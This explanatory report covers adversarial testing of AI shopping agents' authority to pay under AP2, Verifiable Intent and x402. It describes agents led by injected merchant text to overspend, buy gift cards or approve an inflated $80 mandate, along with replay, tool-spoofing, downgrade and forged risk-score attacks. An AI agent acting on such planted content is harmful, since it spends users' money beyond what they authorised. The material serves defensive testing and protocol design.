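# Independent Adversarial Testing of AI Agents' Authority to Pay: Scope, Methods and Precedents

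## What a payment agent's authority consists of and what testing it means

A payment agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that shops and pays on a person's behalf. The person sets a task, such as restocking the kitchen or buying concert tickets when they go on sale. The agent then searches, fills a basket and pays, sometimes days after the person was last involved. Before paying, it must make an authority claim, which consists of an assertion that a named user allowed this payment and the evidence the agent presents. In independent adversarial testing of this claim, someone other than the product's maker tries to get a payment accepted without the user's permission and reports the result.

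Authority is also in question in an ordinary online card payment, but less so, because a person looks at the basket and clicks "buy". In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes the tap or click as a "simple, visible sign of intent" that every party to the sale understood. It showed that a human was there, had seen the basket and the price, and wanted the goods. Thieves with stolen card numbers could fake this sign, so banks added checks such as codes sent to phones, but those checks still assumed that a person was making the purchase.

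When people buy through an agent, they decide what they want earlier and describe it more loosely than they would at a checkout, and a language model turns that description into a shopping basket. The model may misread the request, invent a product detail, or follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page it reads (prompt injection). A merchant cannot tell from the order alone whether the user wanted it.

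Several companies have published protocols that give an agent evidence of its authority to pay, which it can present to others. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a good one to examine because its documentation sets out who must check what. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body whose working groups now continue developing the specification.

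### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. One company may fill several roles, and a company in any role may hand its checks to a contractor, so a tester first has to find out whose software runs a given check.

| Role | Work | Main duty in protecting the user |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the basket, drafts the mandates, and signs the final ones when the user is away | Not to release overlapping authorisations from the same open mandate |
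| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise and signs after they agree | To obtain informed consent on a screen that no language model controls |
| Credential provider (a digital wallet, for example) | Supplies the means of payment | To check the signatures on the payment mandate and every limit in it |
| Merchant | Supplies the goods and a signed checkout | To check the signatures on the checkout mandate, its match with the current basket, and every limit on items and shops |
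| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | To check that the payment credential covers this checkout |

If a card network takes part, it must make the same checks as the credential provider. A verifier is the software that a merchant, credential provider, network or processor uses to accept or reject a mandate.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. The trusted surface therefore may not contain a language model. Deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, must perform every check in the specification, even when the merchant's shopfront is a chatbot.

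A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the network and the processor, so a wallet company need not see what the user is buying. Each type can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one purchase and its amount, while an open mandate sets limits within which the agent may later choose a purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly, much as in an ordinary checkout. A user who will be absent signs open mandates instead, and the agent later signs closed ones. The verifier then receives both and compares them.

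An open mandate would be dangerous to lose because nothing yet ties it to a purchase. AP2 therefore requires it to contain, in a field called `cnf`, the public half of a cryptographic key pair belonging to the agent. Only the holder of the private half can sign a closed mandate that verifies against that public key. The closed mandate also contains a hash of the open one, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An attacker therefore cannot pair a closed mandate with a more generous open one without detection.

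Another hash ties the payment to the basket. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items, prices and total, and the agent computes, by default with the SHA-256 function:

`checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(signed checkout)`

The agent enters this value under the first name in the closed checkout mandate and under the second in the closed payment mandate. If a thief attaches a stolen payment mandate to a different basket, the values will not match and the verifier should reject the mandate. After accepting or rejecting a mandate, the verifier returns a signed receipt that contains a hash of it. In a dispute, an adjudicator can recompute all these values to establish which mandate went with which basket.

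The table simplifies the division of duties, because AP2's documents differ on what the processor must check. The core specification requires the processor only to confirm that the payment credential fits the checkout. The security notes also require it to verify the user's signature on the payment mandate, as the credential provider must. A processor that doesn't verify the signature would therefore pass a test based on the core specification but fail one based on the security notes.

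### A $300 grocery mandate

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the household's groceries for a month, spending at most $300 in total and $150 per purchase, at either of two named shops. In AP2, the `payment.budget` constraint sets the $300 total. It works together with `payment.agent_recurrence`, which lets the agent use the mandate more than once. `payment.amount_range` sets the $150 ceiling, and `payment.allowed_payees` lists the shops. The trusted surface shows these limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar method, creating a signed open payment mandate.

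Let *S* be the total of earlier purchases under the mandate and *a* the amount of the new one. A purchase at an allowed shop passes if

*a* ≤ 150 and *S* + *a* ≤ 300,

and after approval the verifier must add *a* to *S*. Say the agent spends $140 at one shop and $120 at the other, which brings *S* to $260. A further purchase of $60 is well under the ceiling and goes to an allowed shop, but it would take the total to $320, so the verifier must refuse it. A purchase of $40 lands exactly on $300 and passes.

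A verifier can check the ceiling using only the mandate and the new purchase, but to check the budget it also needs a running total of what the agent has spent. The credential provider is the natural place to keep that total, since payments to both shops draw on it, whereas a processor that serves one shop would miss what the agent spent at the other. The verifier also has to handle purchases one after the other. Otherwise, if two purchases of $150 arrive together when *S* is $140, both could pass because each alone would bring the total to $290, even though together they bring it to $440.

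Even in this small example, version 0.2 leaves the right answer unclear in places. The documentation defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. It defines the budget's maximum only as a number, with 1000.00 as the example. One programmer could reasonably store the $300 budget as 300 and another as 30000, and a verifier that read 30000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user allowed. Another rule says that an agent may not present a further open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Taken literally, that would forbid a second grocery trip after a successful first one, which is what the recurrence constraint is meant to allow. Presumably the designers meant the constraint to prevail. Drafts often have such gaps, but a tester cannot fail a product on these points until someone decides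 what the correct behavior is.

The restriction to "groceries" has been lost. AP2's standard constraints on goods specify product identifiers and exact quantities, and such a list cannot cover several checkouts, so it does not work for a month of shopping. The practical options are to restrict the shops and leave the goods open, or to define a new constraint type that every verifier would have to support.

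### Five statements inside one claim

When the agent presents its mandates at the till, it is in effect claiming five different things:

1. The right person signed.
2. This agent holds the key that the mandate names.
3. The purchase is within the limits.
4. The authorisation is current and unspent.
5. The signed limits match what the user meant.

Deterministic code can check all but the last of these by comparing signatures, numbers, dates or stored records. The comparison sometimes establishes slightly less than the plain English suggests.

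AP2 offers two ways to vouch for the signature on a mandate. In one, an outside issuer that the verifier trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the user signs mandates with it. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the consent screen and signs with its own key. Code can confirm in either case that a trusted key produced the signature, but a signature from the company's key establishes only that the company vouches for the user's consent. AP2 requires the company to keep this key out of the agent's reach, but no verifier can tell from a mandate whether the company has done so.

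The consent screen should be tested separately. In AP2's sample request to an external wallet, the agent sends one object with the merchant's name, the amount and the text for the confirmation screen, and a separate object with the mandates to be signed. The trusted surface must display the content of the mandates. A wallet that displayed the first object without comparing it with the second could show the user one amount and sign another. A tester can check for this by sending two objects that don't match and seeing whether the wallet rejects the request.

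Verifying that an agent holds its key is simple, but it shows only that the signature came from the agent the user chose. An agent under an attacker's influence still has its key, so AP2 suggests placing deterministic code between the language model and the key to inspect each closed mandate before signing it. Software that checks an agent's proposed action against rules before the action runs is called an authorisation gateway.

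AP2 requires the verifier to treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. Otherwise, in the grocery case, a verifier that did not recognise `payment.budget` could skip it and enforce the $150 limit on each purchase but no limit on total spending. The sale can still go ahead if the merchant or credential provider brings the user back to approve the closed mandate in person.

To check that an authorisation is current and unspent, the verifier needs records from outside the mandate: the Current time, the running total and the authorisations it has already accepted. Without them, it will accept a replay, in which someone presents a valid authorisation again or somewhere it was not meant for. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, but does not require one. Its protection is weaker still for cancellation. The shopping agent should give users a way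 to manage their live mandates, but AP2's list of verification steps does not include checking whether the user has withdrawn one.

The remaining question is whether the limits match what the user meant. Suppose the user wanted groceries, but the agent buys a $120 gift card at one of the two supermarkets. Every check passes, because the user signed, the key is right, the shop is on the list, and the amount fits both the ceiling and the budget. The verifier cannot detect the mismatch, because no record it receives contains the user's actual wish. The agent drafted the limits from a conversation, and AP2 leaves the method of doing so outside its scope. The protocol can limit the loss, here to $300 at two known shops, but it cannot guarantee that the agent did what the user wanted.

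Descriptions of these systems tend to blur the difference. Fourez asks how anyone can know that an agent is "doing exactly what we asked — and nothing more", and answers with Verifiable Intent, the open specification that Mastercard developed with Google. The technical summary, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), promises only evidence that the agent stayed within the scope the user delegated. It separates limits that a machine can enforce, such as amount and payee, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context.

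Designers can express part of what a user wants as conditions that a verifier can check. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, an individual proposal for extending Mastercard's format, describe an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. The cryptography is valid, but the purchase should not happen. They propose constraints that require the verifier to fetch a signed statement about the outside world, such as confirmation that the market is open, before it looks at the purchase. This works for conditions that someone anticipated and that an outside party can attest to. A rule against gift cards would likewise help the grocery shopper, but it would not prevent the agent from buying thirty jars of mustard. To find out how often an agent's limits and purchases match what people want, a tester has to run experiments with users, or with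 scripted tasks whose intended outcome the tester wrote down in advance, and report a rate rather than a yes or no.

### What the other protocols prove

Verifiable Intent is the closest to AP2, with signatures that run from the credential provider to the user and from the user to the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is narrower. According to the list of checks in Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, it proves that a registered agent sent the request recently, that the request is not a replay, and whether the agent came to browse or to pay. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI uses for purchases in ChatGPT, gives the merchant a single-use token limited to one shop and one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The x402 protocol, which handles payments from crypto wallets, proves that a wallet's key signed a transfer of a set sum to a set recipient.

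The $300 budget therefore has no direct counterpart in several of these systems. Visa (2025) says its protocol conveys the agent's intent, recognition of the consumer and payment data, but does not list a total signed by the user. In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the platform sends the limits to the payment provider without a mandate signed by the user, so the provider has to rely on the platform for what the user approved. The x402 specification explicitly leaves budgets to the paying side. To test whether an agent could overspend, a tester would have to attack the platform or the wallet software, because the merchant's verifier never receives the total.

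According to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), no single agentic standard is likely to win. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, is developing a common way to share what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Tests, audits and certification

A conformance test checks whether a product behaves as its specification requires. For the grocery mandate, a tester submits a purchase of $150.00 and expects acceptance, then one of $150.01 and expects refusal. The tester knows each correct answer beforehand, so anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. A verifier that passes has handled the listed cases correctly, but an attacker may find a case that isn't on the list.

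In an adversarial test, someone tries to make the product accept what it should refuse. The tester starts from a goal, such as a payment to a third shop or a total of $301, and may look for any route to it. That could be making two purchases at the same instant, or placing text on a product page that persuades the agent to buy a gift card. One success proves that the product can fail in this way. If repeated attempts fail, then to judge whether the product is strong or the attack was weak, readers need to know how skilled the testers were, how long they had and how much of the system they could reach.

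An audit examines records, controls and working practices against stated criteria. An auditor might never submit a mandate, but would check which employees can use the agent provider's signing key, or whether the company keeps the receipts needed in a dispute. No verifier can determine these things by inspecting a mandate, so audits complement testing but are a poor substitute for it.

Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a product met stated requirements. It may rest on conformance tests, adversarial tests, audits or a mixture, and its value depends on the requirements and the evidence that the product met them. The statement must also identify the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration it covers. If a company replaces the language model in its shopping agent, the earlier result does not cover the new version.

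Companies use these words loosely. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* has a section called "Testing and launch certification" that asks merchants to complete a list of tests in a trial environment and document them with logs. The tests include recomputing an order total when the shipping option changes and creating a payment token from a valid request. These are sensible checks before launch, but in the stricter vocabulary they are conformance tests that merchants run on their own systems.

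### Who controls the test

Here, a testing programme is vendor-neutral if no company with a product or protocol under test can decide the outcome by writing the tests, running them, funding them or publishing the results. OpenAI's launch list doesn't meet this definition, because OpenAI wrote the tests and the merchant runs them. Mastercard also publishes a checklist for merchants, covering agent signatures, one-time numbers and credential hashes, so the scheme's owner decides what counts as a correct integration. A platform has little reason to write a test that its own design would fail, although neither company hides its role and both lists may find many mistakes.

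Neutral authorship requires that several interests write the test cases together and that no single vendor can remove one. The authors may have commercial ties, since people who understand payment protocols and have no such ties would be hard to find. The people who run the test need enough independence to report a failure without losing by it. The vendor often has the strongest reason to pay for the test, and it can do so without compromising neutrality if the fee is the same for a pass and a fail, and if it cannot hide a bad result and go to a more lenient laboratory. To meet the second condition, the programme has to decide before testing begins what it will publish, including failures and the time it allows for repairs. If the vendor chooses afterwards, the public will mostly see passes.

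## What security analyses of agent payment protocols have found

A testing programme first needs a list of attacks to try, and most such lists come from security analysis. Researchers read a protocol's specification, decide what an attacker could control, and work out how that attacker could get a payment accepted without the user's permission. They often build a small copy of the system to confirm that an attack works. Researchers studying AP2 had to build one because there was no complete public deployment to examine. Their results show that certain attacks are possible, but not how often real products fail. The x402 protocol already carries a lot of traffic, so researchers have been able to test live services.

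### Replay in the first version of AP2

In v0.1, the first version of AP2, a mandate had a signature and an expiry time, but the protocol did not require verifiers to remember which mandates they had accepted. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, examines how such mandates could be replayed under ordinary working conditions, where agents retry requests that time out, run tasks in parallel and leave traces in debugging logs. If an agent gets no reply to a payment request, it may send the request again, and a verifier that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it both times. A mandate meant for one merchant or task can also be presented for another, which can work where several merchants share a payment processor. Anyone who can read the logs could try either kind of replay without interfering with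 the agent.

The eBay researchers proposed a gateway between the agents and the merchants' systems. To catch redirected mandates, it recomputes a hash of the circumstances in which the agent is using the mandate,

`context hash = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)`

where ‖ means joining the values end to end, and compares it with the hash in the signed mandate. A different merchant gives a different hash. To catch repeats, the gateway looks up the mandate's one-time number in a registry and, if the number is new, records it in the same indivisible step, so that two copies arriving together cannot both pass.

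In a simulation, the gateway stopped every attack and the comparison verifier stopped none. The contrast is less impressive because Lan and colleagues wrote the comparison verifier themselves and gave it neither of the gateway's two checks. Testing the checks one at a time was more informative. The registry alone stopped repeats but let redirected mandates through, and the context hash alone did the reverse, so a test suite needs to include both attacks. At 10,000 requests per second, the whole verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, of which 2.5 went to the signature check that every verifier needs. The two new checks added about 1.2 milliseconds, so speed is hardly a reason for a vendor to omit them.

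The gateway would be harder to adopt than its designers suggest. It works only if the signer has put a context hash and a one-time number in the mandate, although the designers describe it as compatible with existing AP2 mandates. It also rejects mandates more than 60 seconds old and deletes their one-time numbers after the same interval. This suits a closed mandate that the agent presents immediately, but for the $300 grocery mandate, a verifier has to keep a record of the spending for a month.

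*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2, released in April 2026, introduced defences against both kinds of replay. That version also added purchases in the user's absence, which gave attackers new targets. The paper still lists replay as a threat, because one open mandate can now lead to many purchases and the verifier has to keep count of them.

### Forty-eight threats to version 0.2

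*Beyond the Mandate* is the fullest analysis of AP2 so far. It starts from eight security requirements, which largely restate the duties that AP2 assigns to each role. The trusted surface must display mandates faithfully and capture consent, signing keys must be kept secret and authorized for their roles, every verifier must itself check signatures, hashes, limits and replays, and evidence must be preserved for disputes. These requirements could nearly serve as the outline of a test suite, but none requires the limits to match what the user meant.

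AP2 leaves companies free to arrange their agents and tools as they like. In the systems that Aviv and colleagues studied, agents exchange messages through the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) and may reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They distinguish five arrangements:

- One shopping agent talks to one merchant agent.
- Each of the two agents also has its own tool server.
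- Each side consists of several cooperating sub-agents.
- A marketplace stands in front of many sellers.
- Both sides use the same tool server.

This list includes an arrangement only if it exposed at least one threat that the others did not. A target of evaluation therefore has to include the arrangement. A shopping agent that passes its tests with a private tool server may not pass them with a shared one.

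For each threat, the researchers recorded who attacks, where, with what access, in which arrangement and for what purpose. They grouped the 48 threats by what the attacker corrupts. The table's last column shows how many of these threats a second method also produced, at least in part.

| Family | What goes wrong | Threats | Rated high | Also found by second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The mandate is valid but means something other than what the user wanted | 10 | 2 | 6 |
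| Authority spoofing | A verifier credits an action to the wrong signer or role | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | A party runs or trusts the wrong software, server or directory entry | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| State binding | An authorisation comes loose from its basket, time or number of uses | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Accountability | The records cannot show who was responsible | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The second method was STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply an older and more general threat-modelling scheme. It found 32 of the 48 threats, 19 fully and 13 partly. Two outside annotators judged the other 16 to be valid and distinct, so a programme that relied on STRIDE-GPT alone would have missed a third of the catalogue. STRIDE-GPT found no threats that the catalogue lacked. This is some evidence that the catalogue is complete, but it is weakened because the researchers ran the tool only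 once per arrangement and gave it their own description of AP2's lifecycle and security properties.

They ranked the threats with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It averages a conventional severity score, on a scale of 0 to 10, with the sum of ten factors such as autonomy, tool use and memory, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The average is then multiplied by 0.97, because the attacks have worked in demonstrations but nobody has seen them in production, and by 1.0, because the ranking assumes no defences. Take the threat that an attacker poisons what an agent reads before it drafts a mandate. Its base score is 8.3 and its agentic factors add up to 6.5, so

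(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1.0 = 7.178 ≈ 7.2.

The High band starts at 7.0, and eight of the 48 threats reach it in at least one arrangement.

The formula gives threats higher scores when they involve an agent. Replay has a high base score, 8.9, but in the simplest arrangement its agentic factors come to only 4.0, so its final score is 6.3, which is Medium. Even a base score of 10 would raise the final score to only 6.8. A tester who followed the ranking would reach replay late, although it is among the easiest attacks to test. Eight independent raters who applied the same rubric agreed with the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. People can evidently use the formula consistently, but nobody has compared its bands with actual losses.

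Aviv and colleagues also assume in the catalogue that implementations follow AP2's rules for cryptography and message formats. A tester should not assume this, because a conformance test has to check whether a particular verifier follows them.

### How a $50 request becomes an $80 authorisation

In Aviv and colleagues' first demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and then leaves it to work alone. The agent consists of several sub-agents, one of which compares each draft open mandate with the user's request and should raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a requested restriction is missing. An update to this sub-agent's prompt has loosened the rule, so it now accepts differences that the surrounding information seems to justify.

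A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need headroom up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. Its price-quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent's software turns this into an open payment mandate with a maximum of 8,000 cents and no list of allowed payees, and the sub-agent does not flag it. The trusted surface shows the user a camera expected to cost $50, with the $80 ceiling and open payee presented as an allowance for checkout, and the user approves. Later the merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80 and the agent signs the closed mandates, with every signature valid and the price within the limit.

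The failed check is the comparison between the request and the draft mandate. An adjudicator with only the mandates and receipts would probably conclude that the user saw the $80 and agreed to it, because those records do not include the $50 limit. A tester can check the comparison by having a mock merchant propose a higher ceiling and then inspecting the open mandate that reaches the trusted surface. The test fails if the mandate's maximum is above $50.

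Aviv and colleagues propose moving the alarm rule from the prompt into deterministic code and never letting a merchant's text raise a limit. They also want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's limit. The trusted surface would have to get that limit from a source the merchant cannot influence, and AP2 does not define this step.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has the same gap. *RAILS* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger and allows up to $60 at approved shops, but the agent orders the 65-watt model. The purchase still passes the full check that *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out for Verifiable Intent credentials. *RAILS* proposes a separate record of what the user required, so that someone can compare it with the item delivered.

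The other four demonstrations involve more ordinary missing checks. In one, a rival merchant on a shared tool server offers a tool whose name resembles that of the official price-quote tool. Some requests go to the rival and reveal live transaction numbers. The rival uses such a number to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which accepts the call because it arrives over a legitimate merchant connection. A tester would make the same call from a merchant's account, which should be refused. In another, a credential provider stores payment tokens for many merchants without recording which merchant each token belongs to, so one merchant can fetch a token that belongs to another merchant's customer. A tester needs only two test merchants to check for this.

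The third attack happens before any mandate exists. When the shopping agent searches for a merchant, the attacker replies with a version identifier that differs from the real one by a single character. An agent that compares identifiers loosely will accept it and fall back to v0.1, which lacks the newer replay defences, when it should abandon the sale. In the last demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent and writes a low risk score into an unsigned field. The credential provider and processor then skip the extra challenge that would have stopped the payment. AP2's reference implementation has such a field, and no verifier checks where its contents came from. A tester can alter the field and see whether any party rejects it.

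The researchers ran all five attacks on a testbed they built, because Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. They did not test whether a bank's or card network's fraud controls would have blocked the payments.

### How well a scanner finds the threats

Aviv and colleagues also turned their catalogue into a scanner with three layers. The first inspects source code and configuration with fixed rules. The second uses a language model to compare how different roles describe the same transaction, and flags cases where one party signs something that another party reads differently. The third runs attacks against a temporary copy of the system.

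They seeded 18 threats in four of the five arrangements and measured recall, which is the share that the scanner found.

| Arrangement | Seeded threats | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Several sub-agents | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Marketplace | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

Each layer found at least one threat that the other two missed, so a programme that used only one of them would leave some threats undetected. For example, only the code inspection caught manipulated tool arguments, and only the live attacks caught tools that ran before the user had consented.

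The numbers are small, and the same researchers planted the threats and built the scanner. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, which the researchers hope to estimate once there are public deployments to scan. The scanner missed poisoned content that an agent reads in the setup with several sub-agents, which is where the camera attack takes place. The live-attack layer did not find that threat in any of the three setups where the researchers had planted it. A fixed set of probes probably lacks the persistence and variety needed to attack a language model.

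### Comparisons across protocols

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), surveyed seven agentic commerce protocols, including AP2 and x402. They divided an agent system into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody of funds and settlement. For each pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who controls the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's defences. For example, a hidden instruction could lead an agent to order an unwanted transfer, which a correctly working wallet would then carry out. They identified 12 attack routes and labelled those with little direct evidence as more speculative.

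Mao and colleagues' method is useful to a tester, but their account of AP2 is less useful. It describes payment intents that agents negotiate over, which do not correspond to the checkout and payment mandates in AP2 v0.2. The survey also concentrates on blockchain and API payments and largely excludes traditional payment systems. Its "ACP" is a blockchain escrow system from Virtuals Protocol, unrelated to the protocol with the same initials that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

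*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compared how protocols give agents reason to trust each other, for instance through signed claims, proofs, financial stakes or reputation. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, it found that no protocol fully secured both the integrity of an authorisation and accountability for settlement. The comparison predates AP2 v0.2, but the two properties still need separate tests, because a verifier can accept only valid mandates while the company behind it loses track of which payments went through.

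### What happened when researchers tested live x402 services

In x402, a buyer's software attaches a signed payment to a web request. The seller usually passes the payment to a facilitator, an outside service that checks the signature and later submits the payment to a blockchain. A seller who delivers after the check but before the payment is final risks not being paid.

Hwang and Choi (2026), in *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, measured the two-phase gap on seven public services. They obtained one valid payment proof from each and sent it in about ten simultaneous requests. Five services delivered once. The other two delivered several times, and in one burst fulfilled all ten requests, although the blockchain recorded a single payment. One of the two was a reference and demonstration site for x402, whose code is the sort that other developers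 copy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions. They derived eight security rules from the protocol, one of which is that the signed payment must match the seller's stated terms. Their tool identifies which features a facilitator supports, alters valid payments to break one rule at a time, and checks the facilitator's replies and the blockchain for the result. They found 49 violations across all eight rules, with at least one in every facilitator. The maintainers acknowledged the problems and adopted mitigations. There is no comparable study of AP2.

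Wang and colleagues also examined 119 million past transactions but could not tell attacks from innocent failures, so the study doesn't show how often criminals exploit the flaws. The victim is usually a seller who delivers without being paid or a facilitator that bears the transaction fees. The flaws rarely affect a user's spending limit, because x402 leaves budgets to the paying side. For AP2, the study is mostly useful for its method. It shows that an outsider can test a payment service without its source code, provided there are clear rules and a way to observe the result.

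*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each x402 flaw to the protocol, to the software kits that developers build on, or to the way a company has set up its service, which helps determine who should fix it. The clearest protocol flaw it reports is that the buyer's signature covers the seller, the amount and the expiry but not the item. A buyer can therefore pay for one item and use the same proof to collect another at the same price. The official kits handled this badly. The Python and TypeScript kits did not check the item, the Java kit compared it with an unsigned field, and the Go kit left the check to the facilitator. A conformance test that checked only what the signature is required to cover would miss this kind of flaw. Finding it takes an adversarial test, or an analyst who asks whether the specification itself is good enough.

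### Proofs that a computer has checked

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) analyses x402 mathematically, which can cover every sequence of events the model allows rather than only those someone has tested. It proves, for instance, that a server resists replay if it claims each combination of payment and item in one indivisible step before delivering, and keeps the claim for longer than the payment stays acceptable. Such a record of claims is essentially the registry that Lan and colleagues proposed for AP2. One live service that made no such claim granted access 248 times for a single payment.

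These are written proofs, so readers have to trust the reasoning. Proof software can check each step, and researchers have used formal tools to analyze chip-card payments. Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked analysis of AP2, Verifiable Intent or x402 itself.

The nearest thing is a model of a payment service for agents by Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*. In their example, a business pauses its booking agent after a $200 hotel payment times out. The payment may still go through, or it may have gone through already with only the reply lost. Let *J* be the payments the service has recorded, *R* the permissions that could still produce a payment, and *E* the payments that have happened. The service must record a payment before it grants permission, which ensures that

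*R* ∪ *E* ⊆ *J*.

When the operator closes the service to new requests, *J* can no longer grow. Once *R* is also empty, *E* cannot grow either, and the operator can settle the accounts from truthful reports on the payments in *J*. The proof checker Lean accepted the argument but rejected it each time the researchers removed one of eight premises.

This matters for cancelled mandates, which AP2's list of verification steps does not cover. A tester should withdraw a mandate while a payment is in progress, then wait to see whether the money moves. The proof also assumes that every payment goes through the one service. If an employee has a second set of credentials, a payment can go unrecorded, and an auditor who sees only the records cannot detect it.

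Formal analysis can also generate tests. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the text of five agent protocols into models and used a program called a model checker to explore the states each model could reach. When a state breaks a rule, the checker returns the steps that led there, and the researchers replayed those steps against real software where they could. The five include A2A and MCP but no payment protocols. Thirty of the failures appeared only when protocols were combined. *AgentRFC* (2026) uses a similar method but checks each rule in a separate run, because the checker would otherwise stop at the first violation.

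Zheng and colleagues also label each failure by whether the specification requires, recommends or omits the missing protection. They call a failure a protocol violation only when the protection is required. AP2 testers could use the same labels where AP2's documents conflict, as they do on the processor's duty to verify signatures.

A model of AP2 could cover two purchases that reach a shared budget at the same moment, but it might miss the camera attack. Aviv and colleagues warn that models in Tamarin or ProVerif, two widely used protocol checkers, will miss such attacks if they include the signed mandates but leave out how the agent came to write them. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by letting the attacker in their model plant instructions in web pages and tool results. Such a model can show that a planted instruction could lead to a bad mandate, but measuring how often a particular agent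 would follow it requires an experiment.

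## Testing the software that checks authority against fixed cases

Once researchers find an attack on a verifier, a tester can often store it as a test vector, a fixed input paired with its correct result. A suite of vectors is a conformance test that anyone can repeat in seconds, on any product and after every code change. It suits the parts of an authority claim that deterministic code can check, but it can't show whether the $300 grocery mandate matches what the user wanted.

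### How a suite of test vectors works

The Agent Identity Protocol, a specification for controlling which tools an agent may use, includes test vectors. One contains a policy that allows only the tool `read_file`, a request to use `delete_file`, and the expected result, `BLOCK` with error code -32001. The test program loads the policy into the product, submits the request and compares the actual result with the expected one. A product that blocks the request but returns a different error code fails.

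Vectors for payment mandates also need a fixed time, because mandates expire. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation were valid for one hour on 28 April 2026. A verifier that used today's date would refuse them all as expired, and the tester would learn nothing about how it handles signatures. The suite therefore supplies a time with the mandate, which the verifier must use instead of its own clock.

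An adapter is a short program that translates between the suite's format and the product's own functions. The vendor usually writes it because they know the product. An independent tester should still read it, because if the adapter performs a check that the product lacks, the product would pass anyway.

The product must also trust the keys that signed the test mandates, which creates a small hazard. FARIGATE, a gateway that checks agents' payments against AP2 mandates, comes with demonstration keys that it already trusts, with instructions in its documentation to replace them. If a customer forgets, anyone who holds the private half of a demonstration key can sign mandates that the live system will accept. A tester can check that the live configuration refuses a mandate signed with a demonstration key.

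### The independent AP2 suite

Good Meta, a Hong Kong developer of agent payment software, publishes a test suite for AP2 on a page titled *Does your agent-payment verifier actually agree with AP2?* Most of its 67 checks are forgeries, such as mandates with tampered signatures, replays and incomplete chains of mandates. Good Meta generated the test vectors with the software development kit (SDK) from AP2's reference implementation, which is the specification authors' own working code. In the 62 core checks, the expected answer is the SDK's answer. The other five are stricter than AP2, so a product can fail them and still conform to AP2.

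The suite's clock is fixed at Unix time 1780000000, the evening of 28 May 2026 in UTC. A vendor either writes an adapter with six functions and runs the checks, or points the page at a verifier that accepts requests over the web. The test program reports an error if any core check fails, so developers can run it automatically after each code change. The suite is open source and has no official standing. Good Meta states that the suite is not an AP2 or FIDO certification and that "conformant" means only that a product reproduces the reference implementation's behavior.

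The suite is independent of Google and FIDO, but it doesn't meet the standard of vendor neutrality set out earlier, because Good Meta also makes a verifier. The page shows a result only for that verifier, which passes. The suite takes its answers from AP2's SDK, which limits how far Good Meta could favour itself, but Good Meta still chose which cases to include.

The published result also omits which version of Good Meta's package was tested. According to Good Meta's documentation, *@goodmeta/agent-verifier*, version 0.2.0 checks "intent" and "cart" mandates, which belong to the first version of AP2. The suite tests the newer kind of mandate, so presumably a later version of the package passed.

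The suite's expected answers come from snapshot e1ea56d of AP2's code, while FARIGATE's developers built their gateway against snapshot b4587ac, tagged v0.2.0. If the code changed between the two, a product that correctly follows one snapshot may give a different answer about a mandate from a product that correctly follows the other. Testers should therefore report the AP2 snapshot, the suite version and the product version with each result.

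### A test set for the grocery mandate

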